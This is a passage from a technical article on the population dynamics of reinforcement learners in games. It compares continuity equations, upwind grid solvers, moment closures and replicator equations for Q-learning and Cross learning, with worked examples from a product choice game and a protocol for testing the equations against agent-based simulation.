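of those agents into the next cell, on the side towards which v_i points. The rest stay. With several actions, each cell has one such fraction per direction and can send agents to several neighbours at once. Every agent that leaves one cell arrives in another, so the total is constant up to rounding error. If the grid covers all the payoffs and initial values, the velocities at its edges point inwards and nobody leaves.

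A cell cannot send away more agents than it holds, so the fractions it sends out in one step must add up to at most 1. This is the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy condition, and it limits the time step. For Q-learners, the sum of the speeds |v_j| is at most α times the largest distance between a value and its payoff, because the choice probabilities add up to 1. Adding actions therefore does not tighten the limit. With α = 0.05 and values up to 3 units from the payoffs, the sum is at most 0.15, so cells of width 0.03 allow steps of up to 0.03/0.15 = 0.2 rounds.

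The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of actions. The range from −1.5 to 1.5 needs 100 cells per action, so m actions need 100^m cells, which is ten billion for five actions. The product choice game has two actions and needs only 10,000 cells. Following it for 500 rounds takes 2,500 steps, or 25 million cell updates, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The upwind scheme also spreads the density more than the equation does. Suppose c_i is 0.2 and all the agents in a cell should move a fifth of a cell to the right. The grid can't represent that, so the scheme moves a fifth of the agents a whole cell. The average movement is correct, but the agents are now in two cells instead of one. In *Probabilistic analysis of the upwind scheme for transport*, Delarue and Lagoutière (2007) treat the scheme as a random walk from cell to cell whose average path follows the true characteristic,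 and they trace the error to the walk's fluctuations around that path.

The size of this numerical diffusion follows from the variance of one step, h²c(1 − c). Dividing by 2Δt gives a diffusion coefficient of

½ |v| h (1 − c).

At a point where p = ½ and the value is one unit from the payoff, α = 0.05 gives v = 0.025. With h = 0.03 and very short steps, the numerical diffusion coefficient is about 0.00038. The agents' random choices produce real noise, which the continuity equation leaves out. The coefficient of this noise at the same point is ½α²p(1 − p) = 0.00031. With steps of 0.2 rounds, the numerical coefficient falls to the same value.

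The numerical diffusion matches the real noise only by coincidence at these settings, so a grid solution could reproduce the spread in a simulation for the wrong reason. Halving the cell width h exposes the problem, because it halves the numerical diffusion but not the real noise. Reducing the numerical diffusion to about a tenth of the real noise takes cells of width 0.003. For two actions, that requires 100 times as many cells and time steps a tenth as long, or 1,000 times the work.

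Delarue, Lagoutière and Vauchelet proved that the upwind solution of the continuity equation differs from the true one, in Wasserstein distance, by at most a constant times (√(th) + h), multiplied by a factor that can grow over time. Halving the guaranteed error may therefore take cells a quarter as wide. Their theorem allows velocity fields with jumps and solutions that collapse into spikes, but it assumes the field is known in advance, whereas the velocity of a Q-learner depends on the computed shares. Earlier work showed that for smooth fields and smooth initial densities, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to h.

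For most purposes the sample of points is better, because it adds no diffusion and the computation it needs does not grow rapidly with m. A grid is worth the computation when one wants to plot the whole density for two actions, or when the model includes a diffusion term, which is easy to add to a grid.

### A test with a known answer

Any solver should first be run on a case with an exact solution. The simplest is random play at τ = 0, where the shares stay at one half. In the product choice game the payoffs are then R_1 = 1 and R_2 = 0.25. Each value approaches its payoff at rate α/2, so the density contracts towards (R_1, R_2) by a factor of exp(−αt/2) along each axis:

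f(q, t) = e^(αt) f_0(R + (q − R)e^(αt/2)).

Here f_0 is the initial density and R = (R_1, R_2). The factor e^(αt) keeps the total at 1 while the occupied area shrinks.

Start with the agents spread evenly over the square from −1.5 to 1.5 on both axes, and take α = 0.05. After 40 rounds, αt/2 equals 1. The exact solution is again a uniform square:

| Quantity | At the start | After 40 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
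| Centre | (0, 0) | (0.632, 0.158) |
| Width | 3 | 1.104 |
| Density inside | 0.111 | 0.821 |
| Standard deviation along each axis | 0.866 | 0.319 |
| Mac share | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An upwind grid with h = 0.03 and short time steps gets the centre right but gives a standard deviation of about 0.330 for the Mac values, nearly 4% too large. Numerical diffusion causes this excess, which should shrink in proportion to h. A larger error, or a total that drifts from 1, points to a mistake in the program.

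Moving the points in steps of one round shrinks the square by a factor of 0.975^40 = 0.363, whereas the equation gives 0.368. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the equation but further from the agents, whose average remaining distance after 40 rounds is exactly 0.975^40. One-round steps are therefore a reasonable default for comparisons with a simulation.

A run with random play tests how the density moves, but not how values feed back into shares. A run with τ set to 3 and all agents starting in a single grid cell tests that feedback. Its result should approach the solution of the two ordinary differential equations as the cells get smaller.

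### Why averages are not enough

Since most users of the model want only the average behaviour, it would be convenient to have equations for the averages alone. The test-function derivation gave the drift of the mean value of Mac as an integral over the density. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for an average over the population, one can split that integral into

d⟨q_1⟩/dt = α[o_1(R_1 − ⟨q_1⟩) − Cov(p_1, q_1)].

The covariance is the obstacle because agents who value Mac highly also choose it more often, and the mean values are not enough to determine how strong this link is. One can derive an equation for the covariance, but it contains further unknown averages, and so does each equation derived for those.

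In one population with τ = 3, every agent is at (0.5, 0.5). In a second population with the same τ, half are Mac enthusiasts at (1, 0) and half are Windows enthusiasts at (0, 1). Both populations have mean values of 0.5 and a Mac share of one half, so the payoff is 1 for Mac and 0.25 for Windows in both. Yet the mean value of Mac rises at 0.25α in the first population and at only 0.024α in the second. This is because the Mac enthusiasts already value Mac at its payoff, while the Windows enthusiasts undervalue it by 1 but try it in fewer than one round in twenty. The mean value of Windows falls almost three times as fast in the second population as in the first.

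The standard remedy is moment closure, which replaces the unknown averages with a formula in the known ones. For a narrow density, the covariance is approximately

τ p_1 p_2 [Var(q_1) − Cov(q_1, q_2)],

with the probabilities taken at the mean values. If the two groups are at (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the formula gives 0.0038 and the true covariance is 0.0037. For the widely separated groups it gives 0.375 instead of 0.226. The predicted mean value of Mac then falls, when in fact it rises.

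Closure works much better for the regret-minimising agents that Hu and colleagues studied in 2025. An agent's regret moves at a rate that is linear in the regret itself, with the same coefficient 1/t for everyone. The variance therefore obeys an equation of its own,

dVar/dt = −2Var/t,

whatever the game and whatever rule turns regrets into choices. The mean still depends on the variance, through the curvature of the softmax function. Hu and colleagues expand that function around the mean, keep terms up to the second order, and solve for mean and variance together. The neglected terms fade as the agents become alike, so the approximation improves with time.

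Q-learners lack this property because their velocity contains the product p_j(q)q_j, which is not linear in q. The closure in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* makes the velocity linear by using the population's average probabilities. Each variance then falls at the rate 2αo_j, and the density keeps its initial shape while being shifted and squeezed along each axis. A solver could follow the whole population with two numbers per action. But this closure predicts that the mean value of Mac rises at 0.25α in both example populations, which is ten times too fast for the divided one.

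### Where a population can come to rest

Long-run outcomes are easier to compute than the path towards them. In a steady state the density no longer changes, so the shares and payoffs are constant. The average squared error of the agents' values for action j must then be constant too. By the continuity equation, it changes at the rate

−2α ∫ p_j(q)(R_j − q_j)² f dq.

Softmax choice gives every action a positive probability, so this rate is zero only if q_j = R_j for every agent. A steady density is therefore a single point, at which all agents value each action at exactly what it pays. The shares satisfy

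o_j = exp(τR_j(o)) / Σ_k exp(τR_k(o)).

Economists call a solution of these equations a quantal response equilibrium. It resembles a Nash equilibrium among players who usually, but not always, choose the better action. As τ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

The rest points depend on the softmax rule and the payoffs, and hardly at all on how the agents learn. Hu and colleagues found that under fictitious play, populations with varied beliefs have the same rest points as uniform ones, and that these are also quantal response equilibria. The rest points of the regret-minimising agents are quantal response equilibria as well. If a game has only one such equilibrium, observing a population's final state will not reveal which of these learning rules its members used.

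The argument requires that all agents face the same payoffs and share the same τ, and that their action probabilities stay positive. Cross learners can stop trying an action altogether, and in 2020 Hu and colleagues found that they have countless steady states, in which agents differ permanently. For Q-learners, the argument shows that initial differences must disappear if the population reaches a steady state, but it doesn't prove that the population reaches one.

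They may take a very long time to do so. An error in an agent's estimate of action j shrinks at the rate αp_j, so it halves in about 0.69/(αp_j) rounds. In the product choice game with τ = 3, once the population settles, each agent chooses Windows about once in 400 rounds. At α = 0.05, an error in its estimate of Windows therefore takes about 5,500 rounds to halve. An agent that undervalues Windows by a whole unit tries it only once in 8,000 rounds, so it corrects its estimate even more slowly.

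This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Hu and colleagues remark in their 2025 paper that differences among agents generally remain under Q-learning. The differences do remain over a few hundred rounds, at least in the values of rarely chosen actions, but they vanish in the long run for softmax learners with common payoffs. Until then they barely affect behaviour, since agents whose value estimates for Windows differ by one unit may all choose Mac more than 99% of the time.

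### Selectivity in the product choice game

In the product choice game, Mac's payoff advantage is R_1 − R_2 = 2.5o_1 − 0.5, so the rest points are the solutions of

ln(o_1/(1 − o_1)) = τ(2.5o_1 − 0.5).

This equation has no formula for o_1, but it is easy to solve for τ:

τ = ln(o_1/(1 − o_1)) / (2.5o_1 − 0.5).

One can draw the whole curve by computing, for each share, the selectivity at which that share is a rest point. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) uses the same method for games between two populations.

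The curve has two branches. One starts at o_1 = 0.5 when τ = 0. Mac has the higher payoff at equal shares, so any selectivity moves the rest point towards Mac. On this branch, o_1 reaches 0.83 at τ = 1 and 0.997 at τ = 3. The other branch lies below the critical mass of o_1 = 0.2 and exists only from τ ≈ 7.84, where o_1 = 0.054. Above that τ, there are two low rest points for each value of τ. At τ = 8 they are at 0.037 and 0.073.

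To see which rest point is stable, suppose the Mac share rises by a small amount ε. Mac's payoff advantage then rises by 2.5ε, and once the agents' values have adjusted, softmax choice raises the share by 2.5τo_1(1 − o_1)ε. The disturbance dies out if the multiplier 2.5τo_1(1 − o_1) is below 1. It is 0.71 at the lower rest point and 1.35 at the upper one, so the population can settle at a Mac share of 3.7% but not at 7.3%. Asynchronous updating changes how fast a disturbance grows or fades, but in this game it does not change the stability condition. Small differences among agents near a rest point do not change the condition either, because they fade separately.

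Exploration lowers the critical mass, which is the unstable rest point. Suppose that at τ = 8, 10% of agents choose Mac, and that the payoffs are 0.85 for Windows and 0.6 for Mac. Suppose also that agents know the Windows payoff. If they knew the Mac payoff too, they would choose Mac 11.9% of the time, so their current estimate of it must be below 0.6. As that estimate rises, so does Mac's share. Exploration keeps more agents on Mac than its payoff would justify, and their presence raises that payoff through the network effect. The critical mass returns to 20% only as τ grows without limit.

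A rest point gives no information about speed. Suppose a uniform population starts at (0, 1), so that it knows what Windows pays when everyone uses it and thinks little of Macs. Solving the two differential equations with α = 0.05 gives these times:

| Selectivity τ | Rest points (Mac share) | Rounds until half choose Mac |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.83 | about 45 |
| 3 | 0.997 | about 180 |
| 6 | above 0.999 | about 3,700 |
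| 8 | 0.037; 0.073 (unstable); above 0.999 | never |

At τ = 6 Mac is still the only possible outcome, but an experimenter who stopped after 1,000 rounds would conclude that the population had settled on Windows. At the start, each agent tries a Mac about once in 400 rounds. Its estimate of a Mac's value rises slowly until enough agents are trying Macs for the network effect to become strong, and then the population switches quickly.

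### What the slope fields show

In 2022, Hu and colleagues used the same pair of equations to draw conclusions about selectivity. They plotted slope fields for several values of τ, with an arrow at each pair of values showing which way a uniform population moves, and used the plots to derive advice for tuning the learners. A higher τ should generally lead more agents to choose Mac eventually. With τ at or below 1, values and policies should settle quickly. With τ above 1, a population that starts with a higher value for Windows should stay with Windows for a significant time before converging to Mac.

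The rest points confirm all of this up to τ ≈ 7.84. Above this threshold, a population that starts on Windows may never leave, and a higher τ, which makes agents more selective, lowers its Mac share instead of raising it. On the lower stable branch, that share falls from 5.4% at the threshold to 3.7% at τ = 8 and 0.8% at τ = 10.

Slope fields also don't show how fast a population moves, because each arrow gives only the ratio v_2/v_1, in which the learning rate and time cancel out. They show that a population will take a detour through high values of Windows, but not whether the detour lasts 180 rounds or 3,700. Hu and colleagues identify rest points by setting this ratio to zero, but that requires only v_2 = 0, and at a rest point v_1 must be zero as well.

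They tested their explanation of the temporary fall in the Mac share by simulating the same initial values with a lower τ, and the fall disappeared. This supports the advice, but lowering τ changes both the starting share and how the population reacts afterwards. An agent that chooses Mac 25% of the time at τ = 3 does so 41% of the time at τ = 1 with the same values, so the less selective population starts much further above the critical mass. Adjusting the initial values to keep the starting share at 25% would separate the two effects.

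The disappearance of a rest point can be useful. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) studies a population locked into a wasteful technology by network effects. The paper's temperature T is the inverse of τ, so raising it makes agents explore more. As T rises past a critical value, the wasteful state merges with an unstable one and both vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. In the paper's illustration, the share of investment in the wasteful technology drops from 69% just before this point to 15% just after it. When T then returns to zero, the population converges to the better technology instead of going back to the wasteful one. This dependence on past settings is called hysteresis.

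Yang and colleagues found the same behaviour in two-player coordination games, where each player has its own temperature. The extra rest points appear in pairs, and the one closer to equal probabilities is unstable, as in the product choice game. In one example, they raised the first player's temperature from 1 to 5 and then lowered it again, while the second player's stayed at 2. The first player's probability of choosing its first action started at 0.05 and ended at 0.997.

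Neither group needs to control exploration directly, because taxing all payoffs at the same rate makes the options more alike and affects the rest points in the same way as lowering τ. In the product choice game with τ = 10, a 22% tax would reduce the effective τ to 7.8, and a population settled on Windows would no longer have a rest point there. If the tax stayed in force until most agents had switched to Macs, they would keep them after its repeal. The switch would take very long at 22% because the population moves extremely slowly just past the threshold. A higher tax would speed it up. Both papers use replicator-type equations that assume synchronous updates. Their rest points also apply to asynchronous Q-learners, but their waiting times do not.

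## Choosing between a density and a replicator equation

With two actions, a replicator equation tracks one number, while the density for Q-learners is a function on a plane. For some learners, the replicator equation loses no information. The clearest example is Cross learning, which adjusts choice probabilities directly without estimating payoffs.

### Cross learning

Let x be a Cross learner's probability of playing action 1. After each round the payoff r raises the probability of the action that earned it:

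x ← x + αr(1 − x) if the agent played action 1,

x ← x − αrx if it played action 2.

Cross's original rule of 1973 has α = 1, and a smaller α gives smaller steps. The agent plays action 1 with probability x and action 2 with probability 1 − x, so the expected change is

x · αR_1(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αR_2 x = αx(1 − x)(R_1 − R_2).

With m actions, the probability x_j of action j changes at the expected rate αx_j(R_j − Σ_k x_k R_k). The sum is the agent's average payoff, so this is the replicator equation. An agent has to play an action to learn from it, which is why the factor x_j appears here and the factor p_j(q) appears in the velocity of a Q-learner.

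Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, that the path of a Cross learner converges to the solution of the replicator equation as the step size shrinks to zero. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners with step size α = 0.001 in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and matching pennies, and the learners' paths followed the replicator equation closely.

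### A density of policies

That result concerns a few individual learners. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, extended it to a population whose agents may all have different policies. If time is measured in units of 1/α rounds, the density of policies for two actions obeys

∂f/∂t + ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(R_1 − R_2) f] = 0.

They named this the replicator continuity equation. The ordinary replicator equation is the special case in which all agents start with the same policy.

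The share of agents playing action 1 is the mean policy x̄. Multiplying the equation by x and integrating gives its rate of change:

dx̄/dt = (R_1 − R_2) ∫ x(1 − x) f dx = (x̄(1 − x̄) − Var x)(R_1 − R_2).

If every agent has x = 0.5, the share moves at 0.25 times the payoff gap. If half the agents are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.16 and the share moves at 0.09 times the gap. A replicator equation for the share alone would use 0.25 in both cases, which is almost three times the correct rate for the divided population.

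The replicator equation still gets the direction right in both cases. Hu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the mean always moves towards the action with the higher current payoff, and moves faster when more agents are undecided. In a game with two actions and fixed payoff functions, the mean therefore cannot cross a critical mass. For Cross learners in the product choice game (with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), the replicator equation would predict the right winner and get only the timing wrong.

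The variance term also explains how one equation can describe both learning and natural selection. If we draw an agent at random and record 1 when it plays action 1 and 0 otherwise, the record has variance x̄(1 − x̄). Part of this variance comes from the randomness of each agent's choice, and the rest, Var x, comes from differences between agents. Learning depends only on the first part, while selection depends on the second because it needs some agents to do better than others.

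*Evolutionary game theory in mixed strategies* (Pinasco, Rodriguez-Cartabia and Saintier, 2020) describes an earlier selection model by Boccabella, Natalini and Pareschi, in which agents never change their policies but policies that earn more than the average become more common. With two actions, the mean moves at Var x times the payoff gap, and a policy that is absent at the start never appears. In the textbook biological model all the variance is between individuals, because each one always plays the same action, while in Börgers and Sarin's model it is all within the individual, because there is one learner per role. In both models the payoff gap is therefore multiplied by the full x̄(1 − x̄). In a varied population of Cross learners, it is multiplied by only the within-individual part.

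### Why agents can stay different

Dividing a Cross learner's velocity by x(1 − x) gives the rate of change of its log-odds:

d/dt ln(x/(1 − x)) = R_1 − R_2.

The right-hand side is the same for every agent, so on the log-odds scale the density shifts without changing shape. Computing it requires only the initial distribution and one differential equation for the distance it has moved. Bielawski and colleagues use a similar reduction to a single number in their discrete-time model, where it works even if agents have different learning rates.

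The ratio between two agents' odds therefore never changes. If one action's payoff stays higher, every agent's odds of choosing it grow without limit, and all agents end up choosing it with probability close to 1. If the game has a mixed equilibrium, the odds stop changing when the payoffs become equal, and the agents are left with different policies.

Suppose agents choose between two routes, and the reward for each route is the share of agents who did not choose it, so R_1 = 1 − o_1 and R_2 = o_1. Half the agents start with probability x = 0.1 of choosing route 1, and half start with x = 0.5. The mean is 0.3, so the rewards are 0.7 for route 1 and 0.3 for route 2, and every agent shifts towards route 1. When the odds of choosing route 1 have tripled, from 1/9 to 1/3 in the first group and from 1 to 3 in the second, the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The mean is now 0.5, so the rewards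 are equal and learning stops. The difference between the groups has grown from 0.4 to 0.5. A population that starts with every agent at 0.3 also reaches a mean of 0.5, but with every agent at 0.5.

Lahkar and Seymour give a two-action example in which differences persist in this way while the mean converges to a mixed equilibrium. Hu and colleagues missed such states when they looked for steady densities of Cross learners. They cancelled the factor R_1 − R_2 from both sides of their equation, which left only states in which every agent always plays one action. But when the payoffs are equal, that factor is zero and every density is steady.

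With steps of ordinary size, the policies keep moving even when both routes pay R. A Cross learner's probability x has no expected change, but each round still pushes it up or down, and the population average of x(1 − x) shrinks by a fraction α²R² per round. For α = 0.1 and R = 0.5, it halves about every 277 rounds. The agents gradually commit to one route or the other while the mean stays at one half, so the shares alone don't reveal the change. If the payoffs then changed, the population would respond half as fast after 277 rounds as at the start.

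Stronger convergence results hold for the mean in potential games, where the payoffs R_j are the slopes of a single function of the shares, called the potential. Many congestion games are potential games, including the two-route example above. Under the replicator continuity equation, each agent contributes to the potential's rate of growth in proportion to the variance of the payoffs under its own policy. A variance cannot be negative, so the potential rises until every agent earns the same from all the actions it still plays. According to Bielawski and colleagues, Lahkar and Seymour proved that in specific classes of potential games the population mean converges to the set of Nash equilibria, although the agents' policies may still differ.

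### Three actions

With three or more actions, differences between agents can change the direction as well as the speed. The mean probability of action j now changes at the rate

dx̄_j/dt = x̄_j(R_j − Σ_k x̄_k R_k) − Σ_k Cov(x_j, x_k) R_k.

The first term is the replicator equation for the shares. With two actions, the covariance term can only slow the replicator dynamics, but with three it can outweigh the first term for one action and not for another.

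Take a coordination game in which each action's payoff is the share of agents choosing it. Suppose 40% of the agents are committed to action 1 and play the three actions with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The other 60% have nearly ruled out action 1 and play them with probabilities 0.01, 0.57 and 0.42. The shares of agents choosing each action are then 39.8%, 34.6% and 25.6%. If every agent had these shares as its policy, they would all converge on action 1, because it has the highest payoff and its lead would keep growing.

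In the divided population, action 1 can gain almost no new players, because the committed agents already play it and the others play it too rarely for it to be reinforced. Meanwhile, the larger group moves from action 3 to action 2, which has a higher payoff. After about three units of time, action 2 has the largest share. It then has the highest payoff, and eventually even the committed agents switch to it.

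Lahkar and Seymour found that in 3×3 coordination games, the variance of the initial policies affects which equilibrium the population selects. In such games, the replicator equation can give the wrong outcome even though it describes every individual learner correctly.

They had to restrict the payoffs to positive numbers because the Cross rule can otherwise produce negative probabilities. With α = 1, an agent at x = 0.25 that received −0.5 from action 1 would next play it with probability −0.125. *The dynamics of generalized reinforcement learning* (Lahkar and Seymour, 2014) extends the rule to negative payoffs and establishes local convergence to the mixed rest point in rock–scissors–paper games.

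### A rule whose mean obeys the replicator equation

The covariance term comes from the product x_j x_k in a Cross learner's velocity. A rule whose velocity is linear in the agent's own policy has no covariance term. Pinasco and colleagues study such a rule for symmetric zero-sum games. Two agents drawn at random play a round, and each then moves a small amount of probability h from the losing action to the winning one, so the loser shifts toward its opponent's action.

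If A is the payoff matrix, p the agent's policy and p̄ the population's mean policy, the velocity is

v_j = h[p_j (A p̄)_j + p̄_j (A p)_j].

Averaging over the population replaces p with p̄ and gives 2h p̄_j (A p̄)_j. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the average payoff of the population against itself is zero, so this is the right-hand side of the replicator equation up to a constant factor, no matter how much the agents differ.

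Pinasco and colleagues prove the result only while the population stays in the region where h is constant. To keep probabilities between 0 and 1, h has to shrink near the edges of the policy space, and once some agents get there the velocity is no longer linear.

This gives a quick test for a new rule, which is to average one agent's velocity over a population with a given mean. If the average depends on anything besides that mean, a replicator equation for the shares is at best an approximation. The accumulated-stimuli rule from earlier fails the test because an agent's velocity depends on the size of its totals. Perepelitsa recovers a form of the replicator equation from this rule only by assuming that all agents have the same or nearly the same totals. He regards that assumption as consistent with the dynamics only when there is a single stable rest point.

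### The replicator equation for Q-learning

In 2003 Tuyls and co-workers, and separately Sato and Crutchfield, derived a replicator equation for Q-learners with softmax choice:

dx_j/dt = ατx_j(R_j − Σ_k x_k R_k) + αx_j Σ_k x_k ln(x_k/x_j).

Here x_j is the agent's probability of action j. The first term is selection, as for Cross learners. The second is an entropy term, which pushes the probabilities towards equality by raising those of rarely played actions. Tuyls and co-workers compared it to mutation in biology. Bloembergen and colleagues call the two terms exploitation and exploration. (With their inverted τ, the first term has α/τ in place of ατ.)

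For two actions the equation becomes

dx/dt = αx(1 − x)[τ(R_1 − R_2) − ln(x/(1 − x))].

In the product choice game with α = 0.1, τ = 3 and a Mac share of 25%, Mac's payoff is 0.125 higher than that of Windows. For an agent that chooses Mac 23.1% of the time, selection raises that probability by 0.7 percentage points per round and the entropy term raises it by 2.1. Most of the predicted movement towards Mac therefore comes from the entropy term, which does not depend on payoffs.

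The entropy term exists because Q-values are running averages, so old payoffs fade and the gap between two values stays bounded. In *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, Mertikopoulos and Sandholm model agents that add up all past payoffs and apply softmax choice to the totals. Old payoffs never fade from these totals, so the model gives the replicator equation without an entropy term.

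In 2022 Hu and colleagues identified two simplifications in the equation for Q-learners. The equation describes an agent by its policy alone, and it assumes that the agent updates all its values in every round. If the agent does update them all, describing it by its policy loses nothing, because the gap g = q_1 − q_2 then changes at the rate α(R_1 − R_2 − g), which gives the equation above under softmax choice.

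To apply the equation to a varied population, Hu and colleagues replace the agent's probabilities x_j with the action shares o_j, which treats the population as one agent with the average policy. They also mention using a separate equation for each initial policy, but consider this intractable because there are infinitely many agents.

If agents with two actions really did update both values every round, one differential equation would be enough even for a varied population. Because the equation for the gap between the two values is linear, every agent's gap at time t is its initial gap multiplied by e^(−αt), plus a number G(t) that is the same for everyone. The differential equation for G, together with the initial distribution of gaps, gives the shares exactly in the small-step limit. With α = 0.1, only 14% of the initial differences in the gaps remain after 20 rounds.

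### Three agents with one policy

We can calculate what is lost by ignoring the separate values. With α = 0.1, τ = 3 and o_1 = 0.25 as before, the reward is 0.75 for Mac and 0.625 for Windows. Suppose three agents value Mac and Windows at (0, 0.4), (−1, −0.6) and (1, 1.4). The gap is −0.4 for each agent, so all three choose Mac with probability 23.1%.

| Agent's values | Drift of q_1 | Drift of q_2 | Drift of the gap under Q-learning | Drift of the gap in the replicator equation |
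| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0.4) | +0.017 | +0.017 | about 0 | +0.0525 |
| (−1, −0.6) | +0.041 | +0.094 | −0.054 | +0.0525 |
| (1, 1.4) | −0.006 | −0.060 | +0.054 | +0.0525 |

The replicator equation predicts that all three agents move towards Mac at the same speed, but the first agent hardly moves. The second, which underrates both products, moves away from Mac at about the predicted speed. The equation is nearly right for the third, which overrates both.

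Adding a constant c to both of an agent's values leaves its policy unchanged but adds α(p_2 − p_1)c to the drift of the gap between them. The level of the values therefore affects the drift unless the agent plays both actions equally often. The replicator equation omits this effect, which grows as agents prefer one action more strongly.

These errors do not reliably cancel across a population. If each of these pairs of values applied to a third of the agents, the Mac share would be 23.1% and would initially fall by about 0.1 percentage points per round, but the replicator equation predicts a rise of about 2.6 points per round.

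### The comparison with simulations

Hu and colleagues tested both models against agent-based simulations with 1,000 agents, averaging 100 runs for each comparison. All these tests used τ = 3.

The first was a public goods game, in which defecting always yields 0.5 more than cooperating. Every agent started with a value of 4 for both actions, far above any payoff in the game, and α was 0.1. The replicator equation got the speed of convergence noticeably wrong, even though the agents were identical at the start and the game has only one equilibrium.

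The high starting values explain much of the error. An agent that begins to favour defection plays it more often, so its inflated value for defection falls faster, which pushes the agent back towards cooperation. The choice stays nearly even until both values have come down. In the replicator equation, cooperation falls from 50% to about 21% in 20 rounds, already close to its final level of 18%. The pair of equations for identical Q-learners gives about 43% after the same 20 rounds. Both models predict the same final level because they have the same rest points.

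A second test used the time-varying product choice game, again with α = 0.1. The initial values varied around −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows. The replicator equation predicted that the population would quickly move to Mac, but in all 100 runs it settled on Windows.

The replicator equation predicts the wrong outcome here because it overstates the speed of the change. The change in the payoff of Windows after round 10 raises the critical mass from 20% to 50%. The initial distributions put the Mac share at about 23%, and the replicator equation takes it past two-thirds by round 10, well above the new threshold. The simulated agents were too slow to reach that threshold in time because they started with low values for both products, like the second agent in the table, and so learned mostly about Windows at first.

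Hu and colleagues tried several distributions of initial values in the ordinary product choice game, with α = 0.05. In all of them, the continuity equation followed the simulated Mac share more closely than the replicator equation did. One setting produced the 50-round dip described earlier, which the continuity equation reproduced, while the replicator equation predicted a quick rise.

Changing α or τ would not have made the replicator equation predict a fall in the Mac share from a start between 20% and 50%. In that range, the selection term is positive because Mac has the higher payoff, and the entropy term is positive because Mac is the less popular product. An observed dip from such a start is good evidence that something outside the equation, such as the level of the agents' values, is driving the population.

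### When the replicator equation is right

Hu and colleagues accept the replicator equation in two situations, where Q-learners behave as if they updated all their values at once.

One is frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Kaisers and Tuyls proposed in 2010 after noticing the mismatch between the equation and the algorithm. They preferred the behaviour that the equation predicted, so they changed the algorithm. When the agent plays action j, it divides the learning rate by the probability of that choice:

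q_j ← q_j + (α/p_j)(r − q_j).

The agent makes this update with probability p_j, so the expected change is α(R_j − q_j). Rarely played actions get less frequent but larger corrections. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe the same method for agents that add up payoffs. Dividing a payoff by the probability of the action that earned it gives an unbiased estimate of that action's payoff.

Dividing by p_j makes an agent overshoot when p_j is smaller than α. With α = 0.1 and p_j = 0.05, for example, the agent moves its estimate by twice the error. Once a population with τ = 3 has settled on Macs, each agent chooses Windows about once in 400 rounds, so α would have to be below 0.0025 to prevent overshooting. An implementation can cap the step instead, but then it again corrects the estimates for the rarest actions too slowly, and the replicator equation is no longer exact for those actions.

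In the other situation, an agent plays many rounds with a fixed policy before it updates. It averages the payoffs from each action over the batch and moves that action's value a fraction α of the way towards the average. The batch has to be long enough to include several plays of the rarest action. If the agent plays that action in one round out of 400, a batch of 4,000 rounds includes ten plays of it on average.

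A small learning rate alone does not make learners approach the replicator equation, even though the equation's derivation also takes a small-step limit. An asynchronous learner with a tiny α still corrects each action's value in proportion to how often it plays that action.

Agents that can see the payoff every action would have given also meet the condition. So do models that assume synchronous updates from the start. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024), players update the value of every action in each step, using its expected payoff against the other players' current strategies. The replicator equation is then the correct small-step limit. Chan and colleagues use it to find how much exploration guarantees a single resting point in large random games. The required amount rises with the number of players and with how closely their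 payoffs agree. For many players with identical payoffs, it is roughly twice the amount required in a zero-sum game with the same number of players.

The replicator equation is most useful for questions about resting points and how many there are. It has a long tradition of results on stability and convergence, and *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) still uses an evolutionary approach to prove convergence in multi-agent reinforcement learning. For standard Q-learners, the replicator equation gives the correct resting points, but its stability results need checking against the asynchronous equations when a game has several populations or many actions.

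The replicator equation saves little computation. For identical Q-learners with m actions, it has m − 1 independent variables and the asynchronous equations have m, so giving up the separate values saves only one equation. For varied Q-learners, a few hundred weighted points in the space of values already take little time to follow.

Direct simulation is also more practical than it used to be. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 200,000 independent learners in random pairwise games, using one learning rule based on policy gradients and another that anticipates how opponents will learn. The second rule promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed it in the hawk–dove game, a contest over a resource in which each player can fight or yield. When a rule's velocity is laborious to derive, as it is for the second rule, simulation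 may be the quickest way to find out how a population behaves.

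## Checking the equation against agent-based simulation

The continuity equation leaves out noise that every real population of learners has, and the convergence theorems are too loose for estimating how much this noise matters for a given N and α. A practical check is to simulate the original learning rule and compare the results with the equation's solution. The comparison needs care because a mismatch in the set-up can be mistaken for a failure of the equation, and averaging over many runs can hide a real failure.

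### A test protocol

1. Match the initial density, including how an agent's values go together. If a program reuses one random number for both of an agent's values, each value has the right distribution but the gaps between them are too narrow. To remove chance from the start altogether, give the solver the simulated agents' own starting values as its sample of points.
2. Match the order of events. In each round all agents choose, then all collect their payoffs, then all learn. An agent that plays 50 games per round must keep the same action throughout. If it chose afresh for every game, it would usually try both actions in every round, and the replicator equation would describe it better.
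3. Match the unit of time. One round counts as one unit if both sides use the same α. An agent with α = 0.1 that learned after each of its 50 games, and not once from the average payoff, would move its value 99.5% of the way to the payoff in a single round. In a program that updates one randomly chosen agent at a time, N updates make one unit.
4. Repeat the simulation with new random numbers, and keep the result of every run as well as the average.
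5. Vary N, α and the number of opponents separately.
6. Compare whole distributions as well as means.

Each change in step 5 tests a different assumption, and raising N tests the large-population limit. With smooth payoffs, and away from a critical mass, the scatter between runs should fall as 1/√N and the error in their average as 1/N. Going from 100 agents to 400 should therefore halve the scatter and cut the error in the average to a quarter. If the error stops shrinking as N grows, the remaining error comes from something other than the finite number of agents.

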